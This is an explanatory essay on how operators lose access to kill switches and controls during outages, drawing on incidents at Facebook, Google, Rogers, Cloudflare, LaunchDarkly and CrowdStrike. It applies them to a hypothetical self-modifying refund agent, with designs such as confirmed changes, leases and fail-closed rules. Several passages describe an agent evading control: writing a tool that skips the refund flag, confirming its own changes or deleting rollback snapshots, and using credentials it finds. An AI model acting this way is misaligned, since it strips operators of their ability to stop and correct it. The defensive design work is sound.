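Facebook lost access to its controls on 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance of the private network that connects its data centres. A command meant to measure the network's capacity disconnected all the data centres. Facebook had a tool to block such mistakes, but a bug kept it from working.

An automatic safeguard then cut off another route. Facebook (2021) explains that its smaller sites answer DNS queries, which translate web addresses into the numerical addresses of servers. If one of these sites cannot reach the data centres, it stops announcing itself to the internet, since the failure suggests that its own connection is faulty. That makes sense when one site has a problem, but this time every site lost contact at once, so they all withdrew and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook.

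Engineers could not reach the data centres through their usual connections, and many of their diagnostic tools failed without DNS. Facebook's out-of-band access, a separate route for such emergencies, was also down. The company's account doesn't explain why. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, which were hard to enter and whose routers were hard to modify even with physical access. Data Center Dynamics adds that employees could not get into their offices because the security login ran on Facebook's own systems.

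The outage lasted about seven hours, but Facebook doesn't say how much of that time went into gaining access. It considers strong everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. A slow recovery is easier to accept when the failed system has stopped than when it is still sending messages or paying refunds. Facebook also had to restore its services gradually, because a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes. It had practised this in drills, though never for the loss of the whole network.

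On 2 June 2019, Google's engineers were still connected to their controls but had too little network capacity to use them properly. Software that automates maintenance had shut down the programs that direct traffic across Google's network, in several locations at once. Google Cloud (2019) attributes this to two configuration errors and a bug. The network was designed to run for a while without those programs, and did so for several minutes before losing much of its capacity. The engineers' tools then competed with customers' traffic for what was left.

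Google's timeline shows where the time went:

| Time (US Pacific) | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:45 | The automation starts shutting programs down | |
| 11:47 | An alert reaches engineers | 2 |
| 13:01 | Engineers know the cause and halt the automation | 74 |
| 14:03 | Rebuilt configuration starts to go out | 62 |
| 15:19 | Network capacity starts to return | 76 |
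| 16:10 | Full service resumes | 51 |

Google had prepared for the loss of its tools. Engineers travelled to secure facilities and gave less urgent traffic a lower priority. These measures helped but took time, and Google doesn't say how many of the 74 minutes were due to the failed tools.

Halting the automation did not restore service, because shutting down the traffic programs had also destroyed their configuration data. Engineers had to rebuild that data and send it out again. Google later decided to store the data so that it would survive such a shutdown, and expected this to make recovery about ten times faster. A shop could make the same mistake by keeping the saved versions of its agent's prompt only on the server it has to shut down.

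Some of Google's customers lost control of their own services for longer. Cloud Endpoints, which manages access to customers' programs, kept using its existing configurations during the incident, but for nearly two days half of the attempts to send it a new one failed. A customer running a bad configuration could have known which version to restore and still needed several attempts to restore it.

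The Canadian telecoms company Rogers took much longer to find the fault in its network. Its outage began at 4:58 a.m. on 8 July 2022, lasted 26 hours and cut off more than 12 million customers, some of whom could not call emergency services. Staff had deleted a filter while tidying the configuration of some routers. Without the filter, a flood of routing information crashed the network's core routers within minutes.

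Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for the Canadian regulator, found that Rogers' management network ran on the core network that had failed. Employees working remotely could not reach the equipment, and the operations centre had no connection from another provider. Many of the people coordinating the repair could not call each other because they used Rogers phones. The company sent competitors' SIM cards to its sites so that staff could talk, and sent people to work on the routers directly.

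Rogers needed about 14 hours to identify the cause. Part of the delay came from lost access, because staff could not at first read the error logs on the crashed routers. Rogers had also made several changes that night, and staff did not know which one to reverse. Xona Partners do not separate the delay caused by each problem. Rogers has since built a separate management network, and it confirmed in a July 2026 letter, included in the record in CRTC's *General Information*, that it has carried out all of Xona's recommended measures.

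### A login that depends on the failed service

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare had a larger outage than the one its kill switch caused less than three weeks later. Most customers could not log in to the dashboard, where they change their settings. The dashboard was mostly working, but its login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for checking that a visitor is human, and Turnstile had failed with the rest of the network.

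The fault began in a file that helps Cloudflare recognise automated visitors. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a program regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to every server. After a change to database permissions, the file filled with duplicate entries and exceeded a size limit, which crashed the software that handled customers' traffic.

Customers without an open session lost access to the Cloudflare dashboard twice, for a total of two and a half hours. The first period lasted from 11:30 to 13:10 UTC. Engineers ended it by changing a storage service that the dashboard needed so that it bypassed the failing software. After Cloudflare replaced the bad file, so many people tried to log in that they overwhelmed the dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30, until engineers added capacity. Customers who happened to have logged in before the trouble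 started could keep working.

Some customers needed that access urgently. Websites on the older version of Cloudflare's software stayed up, but the software scored every visitor as a bot, so sites with a rule to block bots turned away real people. Their owners could have fixed this by switching off that rule, but they would normally do that through the dashboard.

Cloudflare's engineers instead struggled to work out what to restore. For a while some copies of the file were good and others bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence. Both problems made the engineers suspect an attack. They eventually stopped the program that generated the file and put an older copy into service. If they had left the program running, it could have replaced the good copy within five minutes, just as the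 shop's nightly edit could undo a restored prompt.

This outage is more relevant here than the network failures because a program was rewriting a file that determined how the servers behaved, and nobody reviewed each version. The system was self-modifying by a strict definition, though it is as mild a case as a recommender that retrains every night.

### A flag that nobody can change

Many companies rent the service that stores their feature flags and sends changes to their programs. LaunchDarkly sells such a service, and it depended on AWS. On 20 October 2025, a failure at AWS cut off LaunchDarkly's customers from their controls in two ways.

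LaunchDarkly (2025) describes an outage whose first phase lasted nearly 12 hours, until 11:40 a.m. Pacific time. The company's web application and API for US customers became increasingly unstable and then unavailable, so customers could not log in or change their flags. Most types of customer program could still receive flag updates.

In the second phase, customers could log in again, but many of their programs could not receive updates. At 11:48 LaunchDarkly tried to reduce the load on its web application by switching flag updates back to an older route. That route had no flags cached, so customers' programs kept retrying and overwhelmed the servers. About 99% of connections from programs on customers' servers failed worldwide. Europe recovered quickly, but full service did not return in the United States until just after midnight. Like the rollback at Knight Capital, this step restored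 an older setup that no longer suited the conditions, and it caused an outage about as long as the original.

FireHydrant, which sells incident-management software, was one of the customers affected. Its *Service Status Update* (2025) reports that the company's stored flag values expired at 19:08 UTC, 20 minutes after LaunchDarkly's change, and every flag then defaulted to "false". Some of those flags controlled permissions, so people with custom roles lost access, and one large customer could not sign in for 1 hour and 26 minutes. For 1 hour and 14 minutes nobody could page a colleague by hand through the web interface or Slack, though automatic alerts still went out. Engineers restored access by writing the correct values into the code and deploying it, a step that flags are meant to make unnecessary.

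When flags fall back to a default value, a flag's name can determine what happens. Suppose a shop has stopped refunds and its flags then default to "false". Refunds stay off if the flag is called "refunds allowed", but start again if it is called "refunds paused".

LaunchDarkly had another failure on 10 July 2026, when its web application went down and many requests for flag values failed. According to LaunchDarkly's *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* (2026), customers' programs should have kept the last values they had stored or used the values in their code. Keeping the last value is safe if the operator has already turned refunds off, but if the agent starts misbehaving during the outage, that value will leave refunds on.

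Operators can also become unable to tell which supplier has failed. Datadog's *Multiple products impacted with data delays* (2025) acknowledges that the October outage temporarily prevented the monitoring company from updating its public status page. Datadog posted notices inside its product instead.

### A correction that cannot reach the machines

CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 shows that a repair can take much longer than the decision to make it. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its security software. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed.

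Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. The others crashed during startup, often before they could download the correction. In most cases, someone had to start the computer in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key. Some computers recovered after repeated restarts because they eventually stayed up long enough to download the new file. Six days later, CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of the affected Windows installations were back online, though many were still offline.

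CrowdStrike identified the fault and prepared a correct file within an hour and a half, but its delivery system needed the computers to be running, and the fault kept them from running. CrowdStrike's staff wrote the faulty file, but an agent that edits its own start-up code could cut itself off from repairs in the same way. The operator would restore an earlier version in the company's records, but the agent would crash before loading it.

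The shop has one server and could repair it in minutes. If a company's agents ran on 10,000 customers' laptops, repairing the laptops at ten minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, or about 42 weeks for one person working full time. The company would probably have to explain the procedure to its customers and rely on them to follow it.

### People who cannot use a working switch

Yue also had a "stop" command, but she did not know that it had to be sent on its own. The passengers at the station near Boston had an even simpler control, a marked stop button, but walked past it. An operator who has never used a switch may not recognise it, may doubt that it applies or may fear being blamed for using it.

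FireHydrant's outage is the closest documented case to a permission failure. Staff were at work and had the right roles, but the software that checked those roles could no longer confirm them. Facebook's employees had a similar problem getting through their office doors. At Rogers, key staff were available but could not be contacted, which would have delayed any decision that needed their approval.

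None of these reports lists an expired password or an absent manager as a cause, although companies may be reluctant to publish such details. Either could happen at the shop. Suppose the account that controls refunds has a password that expires every 90 days, and staff last used it in spring. When they need it in August, the payment company emails a reset link to the shop's support address. The agent reads that mail, so staff would need its help to remove its access to money.

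Operators can lose access when the login requires a code from the owner's phone and the owner is on a six-hour flight. An agent sending 40 wrong messages a minute would send 14,400 before the plane landed. Giving a second person a working login would remove most of that delay, but it would also give an attacker one more account to steal. That risk is small if the control can only turn refunds off, because an attacker could annoy customers but not take money.

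### Which causes self-modification makes likelier

Nobody can calculate from these incidents how often operators lose access. Companies publish long accounts of failures that millions of people noticed, and an operator who reached the switch in a minute has little reason to write about it. The companies also chose what to include. Even the independent Xona Partners worked mainly from Rogers' answers to their questions. The reports establish that each dependency can fail and roughly how long recovery took when it did.

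They are also mostly about systems that people change. Self-modification should affect some of the causes much more than others:

| Cause | Likelier in a self-modifying system? |
|---|---|
| The stop travels through the system | Yes. The agent can lose an instruction, change how it handles messages or start background work that the stop command misses |
| The controls share the failed network | Only if the agent manages the network or can flood it |
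| The login depends on the failed service | Yes, if the agent can edit the pages or accounts that staff use |
| The flag service is down | No, but a tool that the agent writes may ignore the flag even when the service works |
| The correction cannot reach the machine | Yes. Each edit to start-up code is another chance to break it |
| People lack knowledge or permission | Yes for knowledge, because the system may change after staff have learned to control it |

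The flag case would be the hardest to notice. Suppose the shop's original refund tool checks the refund flag before each payment, and the agent then writes a faster tool without that check. The operator can still turn the flag off, and the dashboard will show "off", but the payments will continue. If the payment company also enforced the flag, the new tool could not bypass it.

Frequent changes also make it harder to know what to reverse. Rogers staff struggled to choose among the changes from one night's maintenance. The operator of an agent like Hope, which averages nearly seven commits a day, would have almost 50 to choose from after a week.

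A long run of successful changes can weaken the checks on the next one. Rogers divided its network upgrade into seven phases and at first rated the whole process high risk. The first five phases went well, so a risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating of the sixth to "low". The lower rating exempted the sixth phase from laboratory tests and senior approval, and that phase brought down the network. An operator who reviews an agent's edits less closely after 50 nights without problems would make the same inference. The earlier edits may have concerned greetings and delivery times, and their success is weak evidence that an edit to the code that receives the stop command is safe.

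## Designing for lost contact

While operators cannot reach the controls, only arrangements they made earlier can limit the harm. The shop's operator can set risky changes to revert automatically, give the agent permissions that expire, decide which functions should continue unattended, and keep a second way to reach the controls. The first three measures will sometimes revert or stop a system that was working well, and the second access route gives attackers another target.

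### Changes that revert unless confirmed

A wrong setting on a distant router can cut the connection that an engineer would use to correct it. A confirmed change keeps such a mistake from becoming permanent:

1. Save the current configuration.
2. Apply the new one and start a timer.
3. If the operator confirms the change before the timer runs out, keep it.
4. Otherwise, restore the saved configuration.

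The fourth step needs no contact, because the operator's silence triggers it. *RFC 6241* (Enns, 2011) specifies this procedure for NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network equipment. The timer runs for 600 seconds by default, and the operator can choose another period or cancel the change early. The device also reverts if the operator's session ends before the confirmation. To avoid that, the operator can attach a code to the change and use it to confirm the change from another session. According to Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, if a change locks the operator out, the automatic rollback restores access once the deadline passes.

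Confirming a change too readily defeats the purpose of requiring confirmation. An open session can survive a change that blocks new logins, as open sessions on Cloudflare's dashboard survived the November 2025 outage. The operator should therefore open a second session and check that it works before confirming.

A revert may also erase a colleague's edits to the same configuration if they were made during the ten-minute wait, so Enns strongly recommends locking the configuration first. If an agent edits its own files all day, its operator would have to block those edits during the wait. The 2011 text requires a device that reboots during the wait to restore the old configuration, but RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* lists a correction to that clause, so it is worth testing what a particular device does.

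The shop could have each of its agent's edits revert unless it is confirmed within ten minutes. The agent now makes its edit at 2:00 a.m., when the staff are asleep, so the edit would revert at 2:10 every night. The shop could move the edit to mid-morning, or let a program outside the agent confirm it after checking that the edited agent still obeys the stop command and the refund flag. The agent must not be able to send the confirmation itself.

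The method limits only some kinds of harm. A version that sends 40 wrong messages a minute would send 400 before the timer ran out, and reverting would not recall them. A fault that takes eight hours to show up in complaints would pass the ten-minute test.

### What OpenClaw restores by itself

OpenClaw relies mainly on checking a configuration before using it. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, the gateway accepts only settings that fully match a published format. It saves a last-known-good copy after each successful start but never restores it automatically. An operator has to run the repair command `openclaw doctor --fix`.

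| Situation | What happens automatically | What is left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Someone saves an invalid edit while the gateway is running | The gateway skips the edit and keeps the last accepted settings | Correct the file |
| OpenClaw's own tools try to write an invalid file, or one less than half the old size | The gateway blocks the write and tries to save the rejected text | Reapply the parts that were wanted |
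| The file has outdated settings at startup | In most installations, the gateway converts them if the whole result is then valid, and keeps the old file | Usually nothing |
| The file is invalid at startup for another reason | The gateway does not start | Run the repair command |

The repair command may restore the last-known-good copy, and it keeps the broken file for inspection. If it cannot save the broken file, it changes nothing (OpenClaw's *Config validation and checks*). Someone starting the gateway at a terminal may be offered the repair immediately. A gateway running as an unattended service prints the command and stops, so it stays down until somebody reads the message (OpenClaw's *Config and migration repairs*).

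A config edit that the gateway skips as invalid can cause trouble much later. OpenClaw's *Config hot reload* says that the gateway leaves the invalid file on disk and reads it again at restart. An agent could run normally on its old settings for three weeks, then fail to start after a power cut, by which time nobody remembers the edit.

If the settings that restrict an agent can't be loaded, refusing to start is still safer than using the defaults, which might lack a restriction that the operator had added. OpenClaw's gateway used to load its defaults when certain files were malformed, but as of *v2026.8.1*, released in summer 2026, it refuses to start.

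All these checks catch malformed settings, but they miss well-formed settings that are wrong, such as a valid address that belongs to someone else's server. ClawHub's *OpenClaw Configuration Management & Emergency Recovery* describes a community add-on that covers this case with a confirmed change. The user takes a snapshot, sets a timer and edits the configuration. If the user doesn't type "accept changes" before the timer runs out, the add-on restores the snapshot and restarts OpenClaw. It keeps the deadline on disk, so after a restart it either resumes the countdown or, if the deadline has passed, restores the snapshot immediately.

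The add-on restores settings and the files that define the agent's persona and instructions. It does not restore the agent's memory, and it restores skills only on request. An automatic restore could therefore produce the kind of mismatch that made the shop's agent read "GW" as gift wrap. The add-on's documentation also warns that a command to kill every process with "openclaw" in its name would kill the rescue timer too.

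A more serious weakness is that the user accepts changes by telling the agent, which then runs the script that turns off the timer. An agent with ordinary access to OpenClaw's own folder, where the snapshots are stored, could accept its own changes or delete the snapshots. According to the add-on's documentation, OpenClaw instantly reloads its last-known-good configuration when a file is invalid, but the project's current documentation contradicts this. Few people seem to have used the add-on; an earlier listing, ClawHub's *OpenClaw Emergency Config Rollback*, showed 114 downloads.

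### Permission that runs out

A confirmed change helps only if the trouble starts with that change. An agent can also go wrong on an ordinary afternoon, just after the operator's connection has failed. A lease is permission to run that expires unless someone renews it, and it limits how long an agent can act without contact:

1. The supervisor permits the agent to act for the next five minutes.
2. Every minute, the operator's side sends a renewal, which moves the end to five minutes from then.
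3. If the time runs out, the supervisor stops the agent.

A lease of length *L* expires *L* after the last renewal to arrive. No renewal can arrive after contact fails, so the agent stops within *L* of losing contact.

Under the same rule, every outage longer than *L* stops the agent, even if nothing is wrong with it. Suppose the shop loses contact with its agent 20 times in a year for ten minutes and once for three hours. The table assumes that the lease is fresh when contact fails and that service resumes as soon as contact returns.

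| | Five-minute lease | One-hour lease |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time a runaway agent continues | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Wrong messages in that time, at 40 a minute | 200 | 2,400 |
| Times a healthy agent stops during the year | 21 | 1 |
| Service lost during the year | 275 minutes | 120 minutes |

The longer lease prevents 20 interruptions and about two and a half hours of downtime a year for the shop, but it could let a runaway agent send 2,200 more wrong messages. That makes it the worse choice if the messages contain refunds and probably the better one if they contain delivery times. The choice makes little difference in a very long outage. If the renewals had depended on LaunchDarkly in October 2025, either lease would have stopped a healthy agent for about 11 hours or more.

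A lease is only as effective as its enforcement. If the supervisor only stops the agent's process, queued messages still go out. Payment tokens that the payment company sets to expire after five minutes stop working everywhere, including in any copies the agent has made. The enforcer also has to use a clock that the agent cannot set.

A dead man's switch is an older form of the same idea, in which the machine runs only while a person keeps doing something. Train drivers hold down a handle or pedal, and the brakes come on if they let go. In 2003 a driver near Sydney died of a heart attack, and his body kept the pedal pressed. Many trains now also sound a signal at intervals and brake if the driver does not respond.

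A script that renews a lease every minute can fail like that pedal, because it may keep sending renewals after the staff have gone home or while none of them can log in. Its renewals show only that the script works. They would be better evidence that staff could still step in if the script first logged in by the same route as the staff and checked that the refund switch responded. Renewal by a person would be stronger evidence still, but someone would have to stay awake to do it. At closing time, the shop could instead issue a lease that ends after 12 hours or $300 in refunds, whichever comes first.

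### What should continue without an operator

A system that fails closed stops acting when it loses its controls, and one that fails open carries on. Few services should do only one or the other. For the shop's agent, the operator could decide function by function:

| Function | After contact fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up an order | Continue | It changes nothing |
| Answering questions about delivery | Continue | Staff can usually correct a wrong answer cheaply |
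| Cancelling an order before dispatch | Continue, up to a daily limit | Otherwise the parcel goes out, and staff can always place the order again |
| Paying or promising refunds | Stop, and pass the request to staff | A customer can wait a day, but the shop may never get the money back |
| Sending bulk email | Stop | Nobody can recall it |
| Editing the prompt, memory, tools or code | Stop | Each edit takes the agent further from the version that the operator last checked |

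Leases of different lengths can enforce this division. Permission to pay refunds or edit files might last five minutes, and permission to answer questions might last a day.

The shop loses very little if the edits stop while the service continues. The agent learns nothing new for a few hours, but it can still write the day's conversations to a log that it does not read back. When contact returns, the operator finds the same version that was running when contact was lost, which makes the fault easier to trace. Last night's instruction to grant every refund would remain in force, but the agent could not pay them.

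Cloudflare plans a similar separation for the system that manages its customers' internet addresses. In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic (2026) describe a design that puts saved snapshots of customers' settings into service. If the database goes bad, Cloudflare will restore an earlier snapshot and temporarily block customers from making changes while their websites stay up.

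Cloudflare's general policy for programs that handle traffic is now to use the last known good configuration when a program receives one it cannot read, which the company calls failing stale. If that copy is missing, the program fails open or closed, as engineers decided in advance for that case. The bot detector that caused the November 2025 outage would fail open, because letting some bots through does less harm than taking websites down. The shop's refund agent should fail closed and pay no one if it can find neither a readable refund limit nor the last good copy.

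### Modes that nobody uses until an emergency

An emergency mode may fail the first time anyone needs it, as Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon, argues in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. A fallback is an alternative method that a program uses only when its normal one fails. Fallbacks are hard to test, so their faults can stay hidden for years, and they often put unusual load on systems that are already struggling.

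His main example dates from around 2001, when Amazon's website began to show delivery speeds for its products. The web servers read this information from a cache, a store of recent answers, and queried the main database directly if the cache failed. When the caches failed at about the same time, all the servers queried the database and overwhelmed it. This took down the whole website and the warehouses, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have missed only the delivery speeds.

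Amazon's preferred alternative is static stability, which Becky Weiss and Mike Furr explain in *Static stability using Availability Zones*. When something it depends on fails, a statically stable system keeps working without having to do anything new. For example, a running cloud server keeps running if the machinery for launching new servers breaks. This approach requires spare capacity. If a service is spread over three sites and must survive the loss of one, each site must be able to carry half the load, so the operator pays for 50% more capacity than the service normally uses.

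Static stability takes little work for flags and prompts. The shop's agent can keep a local copy of its settings and always read from that copy, which the flag service only updates. If the flag service fails, the agent keeps working as before. FireHydrant's programs lacked static stability in October 2025 because their stored flags expired.

Gabrielson's argument also applies to the freeze on edits, because a freeze that begins only in emergencies is a rarely used mode. The shop can avoid this by making the frozen state the normal one. The agent's files are read-only by default, and each morning the operator grants it an hour to edit them. If contact fails, nobody grants the next hour, and the agent keeps running with read-only files, as it does every afternoon.

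Static stability keeps a service running when it loses contact with its operator, whereas a lease stops it once the lease expires. The shop's agent needs static stability for answering questions and short leases for paying refunds, so neither should apply to the whole agent.

### A second way in

Leases and freezes limit the damage while the operator is cut off. Out-of-band access, a separate route to the controls, can help the operator regain control sooner. Google keeps secured rooms, called panic rooms, with dedicated access to its production systems. Its book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a change to an anti-abuse system that set off a bug, making servers crash repeatedly across the company. Internal tools failed too, and engineers who thought the office network had broken went to the panic rooms. The engineer who had made the change noticed the trouble and reversed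 it within about five minutes. The backup tools worked well, but Google concluded that its engineers needed to know them better and test them routinely.

A second route helps less than people expect if it shares something with the first. Suppose the shop's owner can reach the refund switch from the office computer or from a laptop with a mobile connection, and that each route fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both routes fail together with probability

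1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

Now suppose that both logins need a code from the owner's phone, and that the phone is lost, flat or on a plane once in 200 times. That accounts for half of each route's failures. The remaining causes are independent, and each route fails from them once in 199 of the times when the phone does work. The chance that both routes fail is then

1/200 + 199/200 × (1/199)² = 1/199.

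This is about 50 times the first figure. Making the other parts more reliable cannot bring it below 1 in 200, and adding a third route that needs the same phone would barely change it. Adding a second person with a separate phone would help the shop much more.

The second route may also be less reliable than its ordinary failure rate suggests, because the operator needs it when the first has failed, and the same fault may have broken both. Facebook's out-of-band network was down during the October 2021 outage, when engineers needed it. To find shared causes, an operator can check what each route depends on at every step, including the power supply, the internet provider, the password store and the person involved.

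Adding routes makes the operator less likely to lose contact, since one working route is enough, but it also makes a break-in more likely, since an attacker needs only one weak route. If each of two routes has a 1% chance of being broken into during a year, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one is broken into is almost 2%.

Before its 2025 outages, Cloudflare had favoured security over emergency access. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that in both outages, security systems blocked staff from tools they needed for the repair. The company had "break glass" procedures, which let certain people give themselves more access in an emergency, but only a handful of people could use them, and they covered only some of the tools. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services.

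The shop can keep the added risk small by giving everyone on shift a credential that only turns refunds off. A second credential, which can restore versions and turn refunds back on, might work like this:

1. The owner keeps it on paper in a sealed envelope, away from any machine that the agent can read.
2. Whoever opens the envelope and logs in triggers a message to the whole staff.
3. The login works for one hour and then expires.
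4. The owner replaces the credential the next day and checks what the person did with it.

The first step matters because an agent may use any credential it finds, as the PocketOS agent did. An emergency credential would give it more authority than its own credentials do.

### Rehearsing the loss of contact

An operator can learn whether any of this works only by trying it. The shop's rehearsals might use a copy of the current agent for everything except the first:

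| Drill | It passes if |
|---|---|
| Someone on the night shift turns off refunds without the usual login | A test refund fails within a minute |
| Staff block the renewals | Payments stop when the lease ends, including those in the queue |
| Staff apply a valid but wrong setting and do not confirm it | The old setting returns and a new session can log in |
| Staff stop the copy and start it again | It loads the intended version and can read its memory |

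The third drill needs a setting that is wrong but well formed, because a garbled file tests only the format check. The add-on for OpenClaw has a test like this, which sets a two-minute timer, breaks the configuration with plausible values, restarts the program and waits for the rescue. Its instructions warn users to have another way into the machine before running it.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a route is reliable. A route that fails one time in five would pass 12 monthly tests in a row about 7% of the time. Drills are better for finding specific faults than for measuring reliability, and operators have to repeat them after the agent changes itself.

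Google's book describes a drill in which engineers blocked access to a test database to learn which services had hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company could not use important systems. The engineers called off the exercise and tried to roll back the change, but the rollback failed because nobody had tested it. They restored access by another method within an hour. Google then required its staff to test the rollback thoroughly before any exercise on that scale.

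After exercises in smaller teams, Cloudflare held a drill for its whole engineering department on 7 April 2026, and more than 200 people practised the emergency procedures. The company considers the practice useful for building habits but has published no times or failure counts, so outsiders cannot tell how much faster its staff can now gain access.

The drill was part of a repair programme that Cloudflare began after the 2025 outages and finished in spring 2026. The largest change was to slow down configuration releases. Both outages began with a configuration change that reached the whole network within seconds. A new system called Snapstone now releases most such changes gradually, monitors their effects and rolls back automatically. It can handle both data files like the one that failed in November and control flags like the one in December. Cloudflare has also started to run separate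 copies of some services for different groups of customers, and updates reach the free customers first. It has turned lessons from past incidents into written rules, and an automated reviewer checks all code against them and flags departures for further human review.

Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, since gradual release deals with what they had in common, but it is the company's own judgment about faults it already understood. The work also caused another outage on 20 February 2026, when Cloudflare was automating the risky manual job of removing internet addresses that customers no longer wanted to use through its network. A new automatic task requested the list of address blocks awaiting removal, but because of a bug it received the list of all customers' address blocks and began deleting them.

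An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, by which time about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, had gone offline. The task worked through the blocks gradually, which limited the damage. Restoring everything took another 4 hours and 17 minutes by the company's timeline, partly because the new snapshots were not yet in use. Some customers could restore their addresses through the dashboard, but about 300 blocks had also lost their settings, which engineers had to restore. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker that halts changes by any program when they happen too fast or too widely.

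Tuber and Trumic explain that the engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would take to remove an address, but not what would happen when a task made such changes by itself. The shop would leave the same gap if it tested only what its staff do to the agent. It also needs to let the copy run unattended through a night of edits, cut the copy's connection halfway through, and check in the morning what it has done.

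## What the law requires operators to be able to do

None of the laws compared here covers a small shop's refund agent, so the shop holds its drills and issues its leases by choice. Some of these laws already apply to stockbrokers and medical device makers. Providers of some AI systems in the EU will have duties from 2027, and a bill in the US Congress would create them for the largest AI developers. The laws and the bill differ in who must be able to stop a system, how fast, whether that person must also be able to restore an earlier version, and how they treat changes the system makes to itself.

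### Trading firms in the EU

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality" (Article 12). A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so it can withdraw one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

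ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's financial markets regulator, allows a firm with several trading systems to combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button, as long as one decision can withdraw everything at once.

Cancelling orders does not stop the algorithm, which could send new ones a moment later, and it does not reverse completed trades. Other articles deal with the algorithm itself:

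- The firm must be able to shut it down without causing disorderly trading.
- Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds. At the rate Knight Capital lost money, five seconds would have cost about $830,000.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch off automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Knight's runaway code had no such limit.
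- Once a year, the firm must test its systems and controls at twice the highest message volume of the past six months.

The regulation also assumes that people make the changes. Someone designated by senior management must review each material change before it goes live, and the firm must record when the change was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. If an agent edited itself without human review, the firm would have no person to record as having made or approved the change.

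ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risks or compliance. Its examples include retraining a machine-learning component and changing the logic of the kill switch. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If the shop's agent traded shares, nearly all its nightly edits would count as material changes, and a person would have to review each one first. The rules therefore deal with self-modification mainly by prohibiting it without human review. The briefing is not binding, but it indicates how national supervisors are likely to interpret the regulation.

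The regulation does not require a firm to keep an earlier version of its algorithm ready. Firms must plan for a timely return to trading, from a back-up site where appropriate, but that site could be running the same faulty version.

### The US market access rule

The American rule for brokers, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker with access to an exchange to block bad orders before they get there, but does not mention a kill switch. The broker's controls must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these blocks and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

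According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the controls must cover every order, whether a trader typed it or a program generated it. The broker must be able to monitor the controls directly and adjust them in real time. These answers are the views of SEC staff and do not have the force of a rule.

Because the limits are outside the trading program, it matters less whether the program changes itself. A new version is subject to the same limits as the old one, as with the spending cap on Ouroboros. The rule does not require anyone to review the new version. An algorithm that could raise its own limits would be hard to reconcile with "exclusive control", although the rule's wording is mainly meant to keep customers and suppliers away from the controls.

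FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers, lists common failings among firms. Some let an exchange set their limits, and some did not understand how a supplier's controls worked. Others raised a limit temporarily without making sure it was lowered again. FINRA recommends a process for restoring such limits, which reverts a number but does not change the software. FINRA also asks firms whether they use controls such as kill switches to respond to misbehaving algorithms, but this question does not make kill switches compulsory.

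The rule was already in force when Knight's old code ran out of control in 2012, but Knight did not have the required limits in place, and the SEC found that it had broken the rule.

### Medical devices that change within an approved plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises many medical devices before they go on sale, and a significant change can require a new application. This process suits a scanner better than software that learns. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get a set of future changes approved along with the device.

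The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each. According to the National Law Review, the guidance covers changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

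Suppose a program marks possible strokes on brain scans. A plan might let it retrain every three months on scans from new hospitals, provided that each new version still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. The plan would not let the program start recommending drugs. The shop's agent would fit badly into such a plan because nobody can describe a tool the agent has yet to invent.

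This approach suits self-modifying software better than the EU trading rules do, because a person approves a range of changes once instead of reviewing each one. But it governs how changes go into service, and none of the plan's three parts provides a way to stop the software or roll it back. RAPS (2024) reported that the final guidance added a section on version control, and a manufacturer that tracks its versions will at least know which ones it could restore.

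The guidance also contains only recommendations, since "should" in such documents means that something is suggested, not required (FDA, 2024). A manufacturer could propose a different plan, but the FDA would still need to authorise it.

The FDA has started to consider less predictable devices, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on those that use generative AI, including agents. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. Another company may control the foundation model and change it. The discussion paper sets no policy, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

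### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess borrowers. ESMA notes that algorithmic trading is not currently on the high-risk list. A refund agent would not normally be on it either.

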